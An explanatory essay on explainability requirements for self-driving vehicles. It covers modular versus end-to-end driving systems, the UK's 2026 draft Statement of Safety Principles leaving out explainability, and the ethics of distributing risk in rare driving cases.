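# Explainability requirements for self-driving vehicles and the ethical oversight of rare cases

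## What is an automated driving decision, and what does it mean to explain one?

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for at least part of a journey without anyone on board watching the road. Its automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that do the driving. Explainability is the ability to state which factors led an ADS to a decision, in terms a given audience can use. Police can question the driver after an ordinary crash, but after a driverless one they rely on the vehicle's records and whatever its maker can work out from them. How much the maker should have to explain is therefore a legal question as well as an engineering one. In June 2026, the British government left explainability out of its draft safety principles for automated vehicles, although some respondents had warned that this could weaken ethical oversight, which means outside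 scrutiny of how a system distributes risk between people and when it departs from the rules.

In an imagined crash, a driverless car is travelling at 12 m/s (27 mph) when a child steps out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead. A cyclist is approaching in the opposite lane. The car brakes but does not swerve, and it hits the child. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) recounts a starker version posed by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, in which a self-driving vehicle with no one in it hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses.

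### From sensors to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how the classic ADS divides driving into stages, each of which passes its result to the next. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning. Perception turns that data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and velocity. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and speed for the car, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

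In the imagined crash, the sensors first return a few pixels and laser points at the edge of the van. Perception has to separate that shape from the van and label it a pedestrian. Prediction has to estimate whether the pedestrian will stop or keep going. Planning has to compare braking in lane with steering into the cyclist's path.

The car has very little time for any of this, because at 12 m/s it reaches the child in one second. If hard braking slows it by 8 m/s every second, a fair figure for a dry road, it needs 9 m to stop. That leaves 3 m, or a quarter of a second, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take effect. If those steps take half a second, the car has only 6 m left when it begins to slow, and it hits the child at about 7 m/s (16 mph). With the same delay at 9 m/s (20 mph), it would have stopped more than 2 m short of the child. So the cause of the injury might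 be slow perception, a forecast that the child would wait, the weight that planning gave to the cyclist, or the speed the system chose before the child was visible.

An automated driving decision is the planner's selection of one path over the others open to the car, which it makes several times a second. Not swerving may therefore not have been a decision. If the planner never generated a path into the opposite lane, it had no such path to reject, and it would be false to say that the car preferred the cyclist's safety to the child's.

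### Modular and end-to-end designs

How easily anyone can find out which story is true depends on how the developer built the system. In a modular system, engineers specify what passes between the stages, so a person can read it. An investigator might open the log and find that a third of a second after the child appeared, perception still listed a single object, "van". Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of the two designs, lists engineers' ability to trace a malfunction to a module among the modular system's key advantages. The review also notes that errors carry through to later modules, and that a detection module typically passes on only a box and a label for each object, without the surrounding context. Perception is itself usually a neural network, so an investigator can use the log to locate the fault but not to learn why the network took a child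 for part of a van.

An end-to-end model is one learned network that maps sensor input to a driving plan, or straight to steering and acceleration, without separate hand-specified stages. Training adjusts all of its internal values together until the output resembles good driving. The intermediate values affect the output, but nobody assigned them a meaning, and no particular number stands for "child" or "cyclist". According to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), it is difficult to identify where an error began or why a decision was made without intermediate outputs.

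Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies that have adopted this design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes a talk in which Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained his company's switch. He said the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but "codifying human values was really difficult". That difficulty applies directly to the case of the child and the cyclist. In a hand-built planner, somebody has to write down how much risk to a cyclist is worth accepting to spare a pedestrian, and an outsider can then object to the figure. A network that learned from human driving also contains some such trade-off, but it isn't written anywhere in the code.

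In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the London start-up Wayve, says the complaint about opacity was reasonable five or ten years ago but is now out of date, because engineers have good tools for understanding how these networks reason. He also calls it naive to expect to find a single line of code that caused an outcome in a complex intelligent machine. Kendall has a commercial interest in this view, and one of his customers is less sure. Shirouzu, in a Reuters report of July 2026, quotes Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, who finds Wayve's system the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into". Kendall's point about the single line of code also applies to modular systems. In the imagined crash, the approach speed, the late label and the cyclist could all have been necessary to the result.

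Many current designs fall between the two. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes "modular end-to-end" systems such as UniAD, which keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable parts but train them together towards one objective. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does something similar. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model exchange learned values that no one can read directly, but the model also produces a structured description of objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety layer that checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. If such a layer had vetoed a swerve towards the cyclist, the veto and the reason for it could be logged, but the log would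 not explain why the model proposed the swerve. A readable list of objects is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the planner may have relied on the unreadable values as well.

Rare situations strain all of these designs. An edge case is a rare situation that design and testing covered thinly or not at all. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. A car designed for dry roads that drives into a snowstorm has left its domain, and the first thing to explain is why it was still driving. An edge case can also occur inside the domain. The street with the van is presumably well inside the domain of any urban robotaxi, and a child running out between parked vehicles is a standard hazard in driving lessons. But the combination of this gap, this speed and a cyclist closing off the other lane at that moment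 may be rare. Engineers cannot write a rule for each such combination. Learning from human drivers is also difficult in these cases, as Nebot and Berrio Perez point out, because the relevant examples are sparse or absent in the data and people respond to unusual situations inconsistently. Developers add simulated rare events in a second round of training, but this helps only with the events they think to simulate.

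### Four requests after one crash

A parent who asks why the car hit the child could be asking any of four questions, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

The parent may want to know what happened. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from stored records what the system sensed, computed and did. Here it would yield a timeline showing when the child came into view, when the system applied the label "pedestrian", when brake pressure rose, and how fast the car was moving at contact. Even a complete timeline may not establish what caused the collision.

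In the strict sense, explaining a decision means identifying what caused it. The car may have stayed in its lane because of the cyclist, or it may have done so even if the cyclist had not been there. The timeline might look the same in both cases, so testing which is true takes more than reading the log.

A justification is a reason why the decision was acceptable, and it can be completely unrelated to the cause. Suppose the car never detected the cyclist and braked in a straight line only because its software avoids crossing the centre line. Many people would say that this was the right thing to do, even though the cause had nothing to do with the cyclist's safety. On another street, the same software might keep the car in its lane when it could avoid a collision by moving into an empty lane beside it. An observer who had only the justification would not know to expect this.

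Transparency is openness about how the system works in general, including its sensors, its training data, the rules its designers imposed, and the tests it passed. A regulator needs this information to judge a fleet, but it explains very little about any single decision a vehicle makes.

A crash on 23 January 2026 shows how these get mixed up. A driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which is part of the timeline. Waymo also said that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That is a justification, and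 possibly a good one, but it appears to take the initial 17 mph as given. In the notice opening its investigation, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, mentioned school drop-off hours, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. All of these bear on whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph there, which the comparison with a human's braking does not address.

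Even establishing the sequence of events took work. Education Week (2026) relayed an early account from federal regulators in which the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. By March the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had video from a school camera and from the car itself. According to its preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she got out of the rear door of the fifth vehicle in a queue at a junction and crossed quickly in front of that vehicle. The difference affects what the car had to anticipate, because a queue of vehicles outside a school presents different hazards from a single double-parked SUV.

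### Who is asking

What counts as an adequate answer also depends on who wants it. The table applies this to the child and the van.

| Audience | Likely question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why did we brake like that, and am I safe now? | A plain sentence, within seconds |
| Injured person or family | Why did it hit her, and was that avoidable? | The cause in ordinary language, and a justification they can dispute |
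| Crash investigator | What went wrong, and when? | Time-stamped records, and a causal account that someone else can test |
| Regulator | Was this acceptable, and will the rest of the fleet do it again? | The cause, the justification, and general information about the system |
| Engineer | What do we change? | Intermediate values in enough detail to reproduce the fault |

Omeiza and Kunze draw up a similar list in *Explainability*, guidance on the University of York's website. They sort the audiences into end users, developers and technicians, and a group that includes regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. An injured person doesn't fit well into any of these groups. The end users include pedestrians, but as people who signal their intentions to the vehicle, for instance by gesture, and the list has no category for people the vehicle has hurt.

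*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests that a user with little technical expertise may be satisfied with a simple explanation, whereas an engineer needs enough information to debug the system. That seems right for a passenger who wants to know why the car stopped suddenly. The child's parents may have no more technical knowledge than the passenger, but being told only that "a pedestrian entered the road" would insult them. They need nearly as much information as the investigator, in words they can follow, and probably someone independent to vouch for it.

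### The Centre's definition

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, prepared Britain's most developed official treatment of these questions, *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022). Its glossary defines explainability as the ability to understand and summarise a model's "inner workings" and what went into building it.

That definition is close to what this section has called transparency. It concerns a model, while the people in the table are mostly asking about an event. Someone could understand the network's architecture, its training data and the inputs to which it generally responds, and still be unable to say whether the cyclist made any difference that day. The definition also doesn't specify an audience, so an account that only the developer's staff could follow would satisfy it. It also leaves out parts of an ADS other than the model,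 such as a map or a hand-written rule, which may have set the approach speed.

Only the glossary has this omission. The chapter on explainability uses a wider sense, which covers why a system does what it does, both at the time and in hindsight, and the Centre recommended that companies design vehicles so that they can explain key decisions. It also cites a survey of 4,860 members of the British public, which had separate questions on several of these requests. In the survey, 91% agreed that companies must be able to explain the actions their vehicles take, and 92% agreed that investigators must have all the data after a collision. Fewer, 68%, supported making companies publish full details of how their AI systems work, the request closest to the glossary's definition.

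One of the Centre's technical assumptions is now dated. It accepted that computer vision might never be fully interpretable, but was partly reassured that the parts of the system that set speed and direction were often rules-based and so easier to explain. That was a reasonable description of many vehicles in 2022. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla released the first fully end-to-end version of its driving software in 2024. In such a car, the same network recognises the child and sets the speed.

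## Why did Britain leave explainability out of its draft safety principles?

The Centre was writing for a legal framework that Parliament later created with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act allows the Secretary of State for Transport to authorise vehicles to drive themselves on roads in Great Britain, and requires the Secretary of State to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles to guide those decisions. An earlier government had listed explainability as a possible principle, but the draft published in June 2026 omits it.

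### What the statement does

Section 1 of the Act sets out the self-driving test. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper that contains the draft, a vehicle passes if a company designed or adapted it so that one of its features can drive it autonomously, and that feature can do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the statement when considering whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely.

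Section 2 requires the statement and specifies its aims, which the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* set out in June 2025. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads must be safer with these vehicles than without them. Section 38 requires the Secretary of State to monitor authorised vehicles' performance, including how far it is consistent with the statement, and to publish conclusions every year.

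The statement may also matter after a crash. Lightwood (2026), the minister who announced the draft to Parliament, said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the Secretary of State may consider it when deciding whether the regulator should investigate an incident and when choosing a sanction. If the car that hit the child had been on a British road, officials would have used the statement to decide whether to let it drive there, and might have used it again to decide whether it had driven badly enough to punish the company.

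Including a subject in the statement therefore guarantees it a place in the decision to authorise and in the yearly review. The government argues that explainability belongs "elsewhere", meaning in one of the other parts of the framework. Type approval checks a vehicle against technical requirements before it goes on the market. When the government authorises a vehicle, it can impose requirements on the vehicle's authorised self-driving entity, the company legally responsible for how it drives itself. A regulator then monitors vehicles in use, and independent inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame.

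### How explainability got onto the list

Explainability entered the debate as advice on how to investigate crashes. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on self-driving vehicles, and they consulted the public three times before reporting in January 2022. In the first consultation, they asked how investigators should deal with accidents involving driving automation. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, recommended in its reply, *Law Commissions' consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2019), that investigators should be able to interrogate a vehicle's decision-making system after an incident. It drew a comparison with GDPR, the European data protection law, and wrote that "decisions by automated systems must be explainable". It also wanted vehicles to store key data from before,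 during and after any accident.

Most of the laboratory's answer concerns the data. The laboratory asks for common standards on quality and sharing, time stamps accurate enough to match records from different vehicles (a service it provides), and a secure database in which analysts could compare incidents. These measures would help with traceability, but the laboratory does not specify what an explanation should contain or who should receive it. In June 2019, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published an analysis of the responses, *Automated Vehicles*. Omeiza and Kunze, who cite this analysis when quoting the laboratory's advice, complain that they found no more comprehensive guide to the requirements there.

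The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation made a case for explainability in August 2022. It argued that a self-driving vehicle is not a moral agent, so whatever it does has to be traced back to the people who designed and run it. The law commissions had concluded that it would be unreasonable to blame an individual programmer, so responsibility falls to the company. To hold the company responsible for a vehicle's decision, a regulator needs to understand that decision. The Centre expected some opacity and asked for roughly as much explainability as the law now needs to hold a human driver to account.

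It made two recommendations to companies, one for before authorisation and one for after. Before a vehicle goes on the road, the company should have designed it so that someone can explain its key decisions in a "bounded test scenario", a test situation with defined limits. The company would give those explanations to the authorising body as part of its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After a collision, a near miss or another reportable event, the company should be able to explain the key decisions that led up to it well enough for someone to find and correct the cause.

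The explanation after a crash would go to the crash investigators, to the regulator if it was considering a sanction, and to other parties with a legitimate need that the authorities had agreed in advance. The parents in the imagined crash would receive it only if people like them had been included in that last group before the car was authorised.

The Centre knew that the research was unfinished. It kept its recommendations independent of any particular technique and let companies choose, for instance, between reviewing logs and replaying them through a simulator. It also proposed a Committee on AV Ethics and Safety, made up of experts and lay members, to review how much explainability regulators need.

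The Centre extended the laboratory's advice by adding a test before authorisation. It wanted companies to provide explanations both after a crash and when the authorising body decided whether to let the vehicle drive, and the Statement of Safety Principles exists to guide that decision. If the duty applied only after crashes, there would be a decent argument for putting it in the rules on investigations.

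The Automated Vehicles Bill had its first reading in the House of Lords on 8 November 2023. The government published its policy scoping notes two weeks later, according to *Automated Vehicles Act*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Bill* (2024), an updated version of the notes, says they explain how ministers intended to use the powers the Bill would give them. The 2025 call for evidence refers readers to the notes for a list of principles that "might be included" in the statement, and names explainability as one of those "originally proposed for inclusion".

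Explainability was a candidate for the principles, but the government had not promised to include it. The Department for Transport said in 2025 that the previous government had committed, while the Bill was before Parliament, to including a principle on equality and fairness. The department mentioned no such commitment on explainability. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 could therefore leave explainability out without breaking a commitment.

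### The reasons given in 2025

In the call for evidence that opened on 10 June 2025, the Department for Transport proposed leaving three of the earlier candidates out of the statement: the ability to drive without human monitoring or control, cyber resilience (the ability to withstand hacking), and explainability. It said that some themes on the old list were better understood as "enablers" of the statement's safety expectations, and that these three belonged elsewhere in the regulatory regime.

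The department explained its position on explainability in only a few lines. It called explainability "a core enabler of regulating AI safety" and said it was a developing area of research that was under active policy consideration. The department expected explainability to help regulate vehicles in use and to help with no-blame safety investigations. It concluded that expectations for how companies support explainability "may be set within the wider regulatory framework".

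The argument depends mostly on the word "enabler". A safety principle in this scheme describes how a vehicle should drive, while explainability helps a regulator find out whether it drives that way and what to do if it doesn't. A car can brake well for a child even if nobody can say why it braked, so explainability is not part of good driving in the way that spotting hazards is. This is a reason to deal with it in another document. The department never suggested that explainability was unimportant and, if anything, implied the opposite by using the word "core".

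If research has not yet shown how to explain these systems well, that is a reason to hold back from detailed requirements in any document, not just the statement. The Centre faced the same difficulty three years earlier and still recommended a general duty, leaving the method open. The department did not say why that approach would no longer work.

The government also didn't specify which rules would cover explainability, saying only that the "wider regulatory framework" "may" do so. By contrast, the ability to drive without human monitoring was already in section 1(5) of the Act, and type approval and authorisation would supply the detail. Cyber resilience would come under UN Regulation 155, which the government planned to make mandatory for vehicles in Great Britain.

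### What the respondents thought

The Department for Transport published its summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the same day as the draft. The summary covers 80 responses, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals. Safety and road user groups sent 11, research, consultancy and professional bodies 10, and insurers 9. Trade bodies sent 7, and developers and manufacturers also sent 7. The department recorded no responses from disability groups or from academia, although university researchers such as Omeiza and Kunze have done much of the work on how to explain driving decisions.

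Of the 80 respondents, 61 answered the question about the excluded principles. Of those, 37 (61%) agreed with the department's approach, 16 (26%) disagreed and 8 (13%) did not know.

These figures do not measure opinion on explainability alone, because respondents gave a single answer on all three exclusions. Someone who cared only about hacking and someone who cared only about explanations would both have answered "disagree". The department reports that the vast majority of those who disagreed wanted a principle on cyber resilience, explainability, or both, but does not say how many wanted each. Anywhere from a handful to nearly all of the 16 could have objected specifically to the loss of explainability. A respondent with no view on explainability could also reasonably have ticked "agree" because they thought cyber security belonged in type approval.

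The supporters' reasons leave the same doubt. Many simply accepted the department's explanation. The specific reasons that the Department for Transport reports concern the other two principles. Many respondents agreed that type approval and authorisation were better places to assess cyber resilience and the ability to drive without a human, but the department reports no comparable argument about explainability. Some supporters agreed only if the excluded subjects still received proper attention elsewhere and leaving them out did not reduce safety, security or transparency.

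In answers to other questions, several respondents urged the government not to add requirements to those in a forthcoming UN regulation on automated driving systems, arguing that duplication would burden companies and put Britain out of step with other countries. This is another argument for leaving explainability out if an explainability principle counts as an added requirement, though the department doesn't report that anyone made that connection.

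Supporters of an explainability principle argued that people need to understand why a vehicle behaved as it did before they can trust it. They warned that removing explainability could weaken ethical oversight of safety decisions. They also thought its absence could make equity and fairness harder to ensure, which would affect public acceptance.

The department describes these objections very briefly and presents all of them as concerns about public trust. This understates the objection about oversight. A reviewer would want to know whether the planner in the imagined crash gave very little weight to the cyclist's safety, even if every passenger trusted the car completely. If that trust was misplaced, the reviewer would have more reason to want to know. The fairness objection doesn't depend on trust either. Collision records might show that cyclists were harmed more than other road users,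 but to fix that, an engineer would have to know whether the cars were failing to see cyclists or seeing them and passing too close.

The department did not publish who made the arguments on either side or break the answers down by type of organisation, so the summary does not show whether developers and road safety groups disagreed with each other, as one might guess. The best-documented British support for explainability is still the advice of the National Physical Laboratory and the Centre, which both gave before anyone had proposed these exclusions.

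Respondents also asked for things that resemble explainability when answering other questions, but those answers did not count towards the 26%. When the department asked how assessing an automated vehicle might differ from assessing a human driver, some suggested judging vehicles on the reliability and transparency of their decision-making algorithms. Some wanted companies to report enough data about vehicles in service to reconstruct the decision-making that led to an incident. When the department invited ideas for additional principles, some proposed one requiring transparency from manufacturers and the companies responsible for the vehicles.

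Another such request came in response to a question about what would characterise a standard higher than careful and competent human driving. The suggestions included "transparent and risk-based decision taking".

### The draft of June 2026

The draft statement has ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. use the road in accordance with traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times, including during unexpected events
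3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt their driving to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably, and signal their intentions clearly
6. improve road safety for all, avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
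9. operate autonomously only within the limits of their design
10. take account, in their design, of the territory where they will operate.

The Department for Transport deliberately wrote nearly all of the draft principles to describe behaviour that can be seen from outside the vehicle. Respondents had mostly described careful and competent driving in terms of behaviour, as had members of the public in six workshops the department commissioned. Officials can also test behaviour before they authorise a vehicle. They considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but expected British deployments to be too small for some years to show whether a company had met it.

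Explainability does not fit easily into a list of behaviours, which partly explains its absence. But the department did not limit the list to behaviour. Principle 10 also covers the evidence for a vehicle's safety. Where a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should represent comparable places and circumstances, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This requirement concerns how people judge the vehicle, as an explainability principle would, so the format of the statement did not rule one out.

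In its consultation paper, the Department for Transport lists three behaviours that respondents had associated only with automated vehicles: "transparent and risk-based decision taking", continuous learning across a fleet, and the ability to detect and respond to faults. It then says that it has developed principles relating to two of these, but the two it names are compliance with the limits of the vehicle's authorisation and design for the local territory, neither of which is on the list. This may be a drafting slip. The paper gives no reason for leaving out transparent decision taking.

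Principle 6 arguably covers the "risk-based" half of the phrase, since under it vehicles should minimise risk to occupants and other road users. No principle covers the "transparent" half. Principle 5 comes closest, because under it vehicles should behave in ways that other people on the road understand. That would help a cyclist tell that a car is about to turn, but it wouldn't help her find out afterwards why the car turned into her.

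The department returned to the three excluded principles near the end of the paper. The table compares the department's position there with its position a year earlier.

| Excluded principle | Where it belonged in June 2025 | Where it belonged in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without human monitoring or control | In the Act, with detail from type approval and authorisation | Implicit in the statement |
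| Cyber resilience | UN Regulation 155, through type approval | Elsewhere; a separate paper on the regulatory framework sets out the emerging approach |
| Explainability | Possibly the wider regulatory framework | Elsewhere; no document or process named |

The Department for Transport now gave a shorter explanation for leaving out explainability. It wrote that, having considered the responses, it still believed that cyber resilience and explainability were "best dealt with elsewhere". It did not repeat that explainability was a core enabler or would help regulators and investigators, and it did not answer the objections about trust, oversight and fairness. It referred readers to its paper *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* for cyber security, but gave no reference for explainability.

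The department also considered but left out a principle on participating fully in incident investigations and another on sharing what companies learn from incidents. It explained these omissions more fully. It noted that conditions of authorisation can oblige companies to share what they learn, and that the Act provides for independent investigations and includes powers to monitor safety data and enforce compliance. A duty to explain could presumably be imposed in the same ways, but the department did not say that it would be.

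Alignment with international rules may be part of the reason. The Department for Transport cited it as a reason for setting the overall safety standard at the level of careful and competent drivers rather than higher, because a stricter British standard could place additional requirements on developers and slow deployment. It did not cite alignment as a reason for leaving out explainability, and its published reasoning does not show that it considered the drawbacks of an explainability principle.

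The consultation left the question open by asking respondents whether the statement should include any of the excluded areas, and why. Lightwood told Parliament that the consultation would run until September 2026 and that, subject to the outcome, the government would lay the statement before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve the statement before it takes effect. Any duty to explain would now have to go in the rest of the framework, which the Department for Transport expects to be in place in the second half of 2027.

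## Why do rare cases need more than safety statistics?

The British draft mostly describes how vehicles should behave, and the obvious way to judge behaviour is to count injuries. But total injuries can fall while injuries to some road users rise, so it may still be necessary to ask how self-driving cars reach particular decisions even if they hurt fewer people than careful human drivers would. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful human drivers would injure 100 people a year on the streets a robotaxi fleet serves, 80 in cars and 20 on foot or on bicycles. The fleet injures 40, 10 in cars and 30 on foot or on bicycles. Total injuries are 60% lower than with human drivers, but injuries to people outside cars are 50% higher. In *Enter Technico*, his review of a book on self-driving dilemmas, Hölzer (2025) warns that a fleet that crashes less often may simply have moved the risk from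 its occupants to more vulnerable people.

Breaking the figures down by group would expose that problem, but it would not reveal consistent failure in a kind of emergency that arises ten times a year. If the fleet got all ten wrong and injured one more person each time, the total would rise from 40 to 50, still half the human figure.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by an independent group of fourteen experts set up by the European Commission, gives several more reasons for caution. Serious crashes are rare, many go unrecorded, and automated vehicles often drive on easier roads in better weather than the human drivers they are compared with. The group thought that conclusive injury statistics might take decades. Waymo's fleet has since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, so that estimate now looks too pessimistic for overall injury rates in the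 places where it operates, but it still seems about right for rare situations.

### Five ethical questions

Different edge cases require different kinds of judgment. In the best-known cases, harm is unavoidable and people must judge whom the car may endanger. The case of the child and the cyclist comes close to this.

A car overtaking a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave, and leaving more room brings it closer to oncoming traffic. Cars overtake cyclists often and almost never crash, so injuries are rare, but the ethical question of how to distribute small risks arises throughout everyday driving. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, points out that even routine choices about braking and distance determine who is exposed to more risk.

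In other cases, the question is whether the car may break a rule. For example, an ambulance may come up behind it in a narrow street where the car can only make room by mounting the kerb. The European expert group identified three options. Lawmakers could change the rule, the car could hand the decision to a human, or the car could be allowed to break the rule only if it can explain why, with the courts deciding whether it was justified. The group did not accept comfort or efficiency as a reason to break a rule.

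The British public may not have a settled view on whether self-driving vehicles should break road rules to avoid injuring someone. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about an imagined self-driving bus service. Survey respondents preferred the bus to minimise harm rather than obey a road rule and injure someone, but workshop participants strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules. The researchers think people may have understood the scenarios differently.

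A car may also meet a person or object unlike anything in its training data, such as someone in a wheelchair pulling a trailer. Someone must then decide who should bear the risk created by gaps in that data. Hölzer traces such unequal treatment to three sources. Sensors detect small bodies less easily, which puts children at a disadvantage. Training data may contain too few examples of some groups. And developers who don't break down their test results by, say, skin tone or body size may never notice the difference. He adds that engineers can reduce the sensor problem but not remove it, so somebody has to decide how much unequal treatment is tolerable.

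Finally, rare cases can arise after a collision. The German report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) requires a vehicle to put itself into a "safe condition" in an emergency without human help, but leaves the definition of that condition to later harmonisation. Pulling over to the side of the road is usually safe, but it could kill a person the car has just hit if they are underneath it.

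### What ten good outcomes prove

Suppose a fleet's cars meet an ambulance in a blocked street ten times a year and make way properly every time. If the encounters are independent and each has a failure probability of *p*, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. That falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), which is about 26%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 26%, so a year without failures cannot rule out, at that confidence level, a system that fails one time in four.

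The bound means only that ten successes are too few to rule out a failure rate that high, not that the cars probably fail that often. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 successes without a failure, or about thirty years of encounters. A fleet ten times the size would need about three years, but the company would presumably have changed the software several times by then. The European expert group wanted each new model or update to meet its safety requirement separately, which would restart the count each time. The company can also simulate the encounter thousands of times. That evidence is useful to the extent that the simulated ambulances, and the drivers around them, behave like real ones.

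Examining the ten decisions adds evidence that the outcomes alone can't provide. A reviewer might find that in seven of them the car was already stationary in traffic and the ambulance got past without the car's help. That would leave only three real successes and raise the upper bound to 63%. If the reviewer then found that in all three the car reacted to the siren and not to the flashing lights, an engineer would know to test it with an ambulance that has its siren off.

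Even good explanations of ten cases can't give a reviewer the statistical evidence that three hundred cases would. They don't establish a failure rate, and they reveal little about situations the fleet has not met. They also don't settle whether the car *should* have mounted the kerb, because that requires a standard to judge it by.

### Braking or swerving

Much depends on that standard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the planner in the imagined crash can either brake in its lane or swerve into the cyclist's path. It estimates each person's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity, rated from 0 to 1.

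| | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Passenger | 0.06 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | **0.14** | **0.13** |
| **Highest for any one person** | **0.08** | **0.12** |

A planner that minimises the total risk will swerve, while one that minimises the worst individual risk will brake. Both rules have respectable defenders, and a car with no faults could follow either. The totals are so close that a small error would change the first planner's choice. If the cyclist's true figure were 0.14, both planners would brake.

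A witness on the pavement can see that the car swerved, but not why. A planner that minimises total harm would swerve, and so would one that minimises only its passenger's risk, which drops from 0.06 to zero. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier design that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risk in that order. With pedestrians ranked first, that design would also make the car swerve. If the car brakes instead, it may be protecting the person at greatest risk, or it may be programmed never to cross the centre line.

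These rules would produce different behaviour on other streets. If swerving meant hitting a wall and hurting the passenger, the selfish planner would brake. An observer who saw enough varied emergencies could work out from behaviour alone which rule the developer had built in, but such emergencies are, by definition, too rare for that.

### What the ethics commissions decided

A former constitutional court judge led the German Ethics Commission, whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car industry executives. Several of its twenty rules are relevant to the choice between the child and the cyclist. Developers must design vehicles to drive defensively so that dilemmas do not arise. Human life takes priority over property and animals. When harm is unavoidable, the vehicle must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and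 nobody may "offset" victims against one another. People who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who don't. The commission thought a genuine choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

Under the same rules, programming a vehicle to reduce the number of injuries may also be justifiable, which looks a lot like offsetting. The commission tried to reconcile the two by considering when the choice is made. Before anyone knows who will be in danger, a rule that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the person it eventually harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in each person's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people nobody can yet identify. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice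 one person to save several. Where several people are in imminent danger, it thought saving as many as possible might be reasonable, but admitted that it had not reached full agreement.

In the worked example, the cyclist was in no danger until the car swerved, so the ban on offsetting seems to favour braking. A manufacturer could reply that a rule that minimises total harm makes everyone safer over time, including cyclists. That might be true, but the commission's condition was that the risk must decrease equally for everyone, and cyclists could easily fare worse if they are often the ones beside a car that has nowhere else to swerve. Checking this would require analysing thousands of possible encounters, and the log of one crash would be of little use.

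The European expert group was more willing to say what vehicles should do. It recommended that automated vehicles expose no category of road user to more risk than an appropriate benchmark based on conventional driving. It also wanted vehicles to help correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of deaths for their time on the road, policymakers might require cars to slow down near them or give them more space, provided total harm to other groups does not rise. Santoni de Sio (2021), the rapporteur who drafted the group's report, explains in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that the aim is to give vulnerable people the same level of safety as everyone else, which may require treating them differently.

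The group treated dilemmas as an extreme case of this everyday risk management. It argued that it may be hard to say exactly when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma, and that the outcomes of the car's options may be very uncertain. It therefore proposed judging the whole sequence of events. Under its proposal, a car's action in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's principles throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

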